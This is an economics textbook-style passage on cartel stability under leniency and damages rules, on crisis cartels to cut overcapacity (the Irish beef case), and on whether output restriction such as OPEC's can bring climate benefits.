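Under a leniency programme, the first cartel member to report the others escapes its fine. In the EU, later applicants can get reductions of up to 50%. To see how this affects stability, suppose that in each period of full collusion there is a 10% chance that the authorities discover the cartel, fine each member 700 and end the collusion for good. Members otherwise use the trigger strategy. A member that complies earns 180 more than its Cournot profit in each period but expects to pay 70 in fines. A member that cheats earns 504 more than its Cournot profit once, and still faces the 10% chance of a fine in that period. Complying is at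 least as good if

(180 − 70)/(1 − 0.9δ) ≥ 504 − 70,

which requires a discount factor δ of about 0.83. Without enforcement the threshold was 0.643. If the cheat can also report the cartel and avoid the fine, the right-hand side becomes 504 and the threshold rises to about 0.87.

Immunity is worth more than this when the fine covers many past years, as it does in the EU. Cartel members may also report because they fear that someone else will report first. Padilla and colleagues call this a "race to the door" and note that over half of the fines the Commission has issued since 1998 include a leniency reduction. In the United States, a whistleblower programme creates a second race, because an employee may report before the company does.

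Levenstein and Suslow found in a 2011 study that cartels became significantly more likely to end after 1995, when authorities expanded their enforcement against international cartels. That fits the theory, although leniency was only one of the changes. A drawback of leniency is that it lowers the penalties cartels pay. Bolotova and Connor thought this might help explain why the cartels that overcharged most tended to pay less.

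Cartels can respond to the threat of damages by overcharging less. Suppose buyers have a 25% chance of recovering treble damages for each period's overcharge. Full collusion is then unprofitable, since each firm earns 180 in extra profit but faces expected damages of 202.5. But if each firm cuts its output by only 1.5 units, the price rises to 52.5 and each expects to gain about 3 per period after damages. Padilla and colleagues similarly find that private damages claims often lead to more collusion but lower overcharges.

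A fine that does not depend on the overcharge has the opposite effect. An expected fine of 70 per period exceeds the extra profit from cutting output by less than about 1.3 units per firm, so the small cuts that even impatient firms could otherwise sustain become unprofitable.

### Paying firms to close

The claim that a bare output restriction has no offsetting benefit is harder to defend in an industry with too much capacity. Firms in such industries sometimes ask permission to form a crisis cartel, which would reduce capacity in an orderly way.

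Irish beef processors tried this after a 1998 study, commissioned by the government and the industry, found serious overcapacity. The Irish Examiner's *Beef scheme not compatible with EU law, finds European court* reports that the study recommended reducing the number of processors from 20 to between four and six. The processors' scheme aimed to cut capacity by 25% and compensate the firms that left. The Irish Competition Authority challenged it, arguing that consumers would pay more for beef. Farmers Weekly's *Irish meat processing industry faces cuts* reports that the Irish High Court rejected this argument, and that some plants were working a three-day week.

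The Irish Supreme Court then referred the case to the European Court of Justice. *Opinion of Advocate General Trstenjak* (2008) analysed the scheme under the treaty's provision on limiting production. The court held in *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008) that such an agreement has the object of restricting competition. The processors could raise the industry's difficulties only under the treaty's separate defence. The European Commission (2008) welcomed the ruling as confirmation that agreements between competitors to restrict capacity or production are hardcore restrictions.

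The processors' argument has some economic merit. With the fixed cost of 300 from the earlier example, four firms can cover their costs but five cannot, so each of the five may stay and lose money in the hope that another will leave first. An agreement could end these losses sooner.

But firms that can agree on closures are likely to close too many plants for the buyers' good. Compare the market after one closure, which competition would eventually bring about, with the market after two:

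| Firms left open | Price | Profit of each after fixed cost | Consumer surplus | Total surplus after fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | −75 | 2,812.5 | 2,437.5 |
| 4 | 48 | 24 | 2,592 | 2,688 |
| 3 | 52.5 | 206 | 2,278 | 2,897 |

The three remaining firms would pay a second firm to leave. Total surplus would rise by 209, because closing one plant saves 300 in fixed costs, but buyers would lose 314. The defence therefore succeeds if the aim is to maximise total surplus, but fails under Article 101, which requires that buyers share in the benefit.

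A practical objection is that the estimated saving depends on the firms' own account of their costs and of how long the excess capacity would otherwise last, and they have good reason to exaggerate both. A merger can also close surplus plants, and the authorities can check its claimed savings beforehand. However, each of the five firms might prefer to let others merge and bear the cost of closing plants, so mergers may not solve the problem quickly.

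### Restraint that benefits third parties

Some competitors say they restrict trade to benefit people outside the market. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Prosocial Cartels?* (2026), Madhavi Singh discusses advertiser boycotts and coalitions for moderating online content, which increasingly combine social and commercial aims. Singh argues that courts should judge such groups under the rule of reason, and that giving them free-speech immunity under the First Amendment would undermine antitrust law.

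The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on boycotts. In 1982 it protected a civil-rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. In 1990 it refused to protect lawyers in Washington who had stopped taking court-appointed work until their fees rose. The lawyers said better pay would help poor defendants, but they also stood to gain.

Singh's approach would let defendants argue their case, but a court might still refuse to count the benefits they cite. In 1978 the Supreme Court did not let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that the ban protected public safety, because the rule of reason considers only effects on competition. A cartel's defense that it cut pollution by producing less might fail for the same reason.

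Economists count such benefits. Suppose each unit the five firms make causes harm h to people who neither make nor buy it. The best output for society is 90 − h. If h is 15, this equals the Cournot output of 75. If h is more than 30, society is better off with the cartel's 45 units than with the Cournot output. The economist James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that market power can offset the overproduction of harmful goods.

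A tax can achieve the same reduction without a cartel. If the government charged 36 per unit, the five firms would each make 9 units in the Cournot equilibrium and the price would be 75, as under full collusion. The government would collect 1,620 and the firms would earn 405 between them, whereas a cartel would keep all 2,025. The government could also set the tax to match the harm, while a cartel would make 45 units whether or not its product was harmful.

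That answer depends on the government imposing the tax. Most emissions from oil have gone untaxed or undertaxed, so OPEC is the most serious test of this defence. US courts have declined to hear antitrust claims against OPEC, partly because its members are sovereign states.

Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* how much more carbon dioxide the oil industry would have released between 1970 and 2021 under perfect competition. They used the costs and capacity of almost all the world's oil fields to work out which would have operated. They found that market power reduced emissions because the world burned less oil. But it also made each barrel dirtier on average, because OPEC held back cheap oil and other producers replaced some of it from costlier fields, which usually emit more per barrel.

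The reduction in volume was far more important. Market power prevented about 67.7 billion tonnes of emissions, a benefit with a present value of $4.1 trillion at a social cost of carbon of $250 per tonne. This benefit substantially exceeded the estimated welfare loss from higher prices and misplaced production.

Benchekroun, van der Meijden and Withagen (2018), in *OPEC, Shale Oil, and Global Warming*, put more weight on the order in which producers extract oil. In their model, OPEC's market power contributes to global warming because producers start extracting expensive, dirty oil before OPEC's reserves run out. This order also wastes money. Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, in *(Mis)Allocation, Market Power, and Global Oil Extraction*, estimated that production from the wrong fields cost $744 billion between 1970 and 2014, and attributed 14–22% of this, or roughly $105–163 billion,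 to market power. That is much less than the $4.1 trillion climate benefit, though the two figures cover different periods.

The estimated climate benefit is for the whole industry, not OPEC alone, because the comparison with perfect competition also removes the effects of taxes, subsidies and other distortions. Oil that stays in the ground this year may also be extracted later, so part of the benefit is delay. *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* explicitly does not argue for keeping OPEC and leaves out the transfer from oil-consuming to oil-producing countries. Four of its five authors revisit OPEC's effect on welfare in *Beyond the First Best* (2026).

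The estimate is good evidence that restricting output can benefit the world when governments fail to tax a harmful product. The objection about transfers still applies, because oil buyers paid the higher price and OPEC's members kept much of the money.

A cartel is also an unreliable way to protect the climate, because its members can leave. The United Arab Emirates left OPEC in May 2026, and *Iraq versus OPEC* (Hanke and Orvin, 2026) urges Iraq to do the same.
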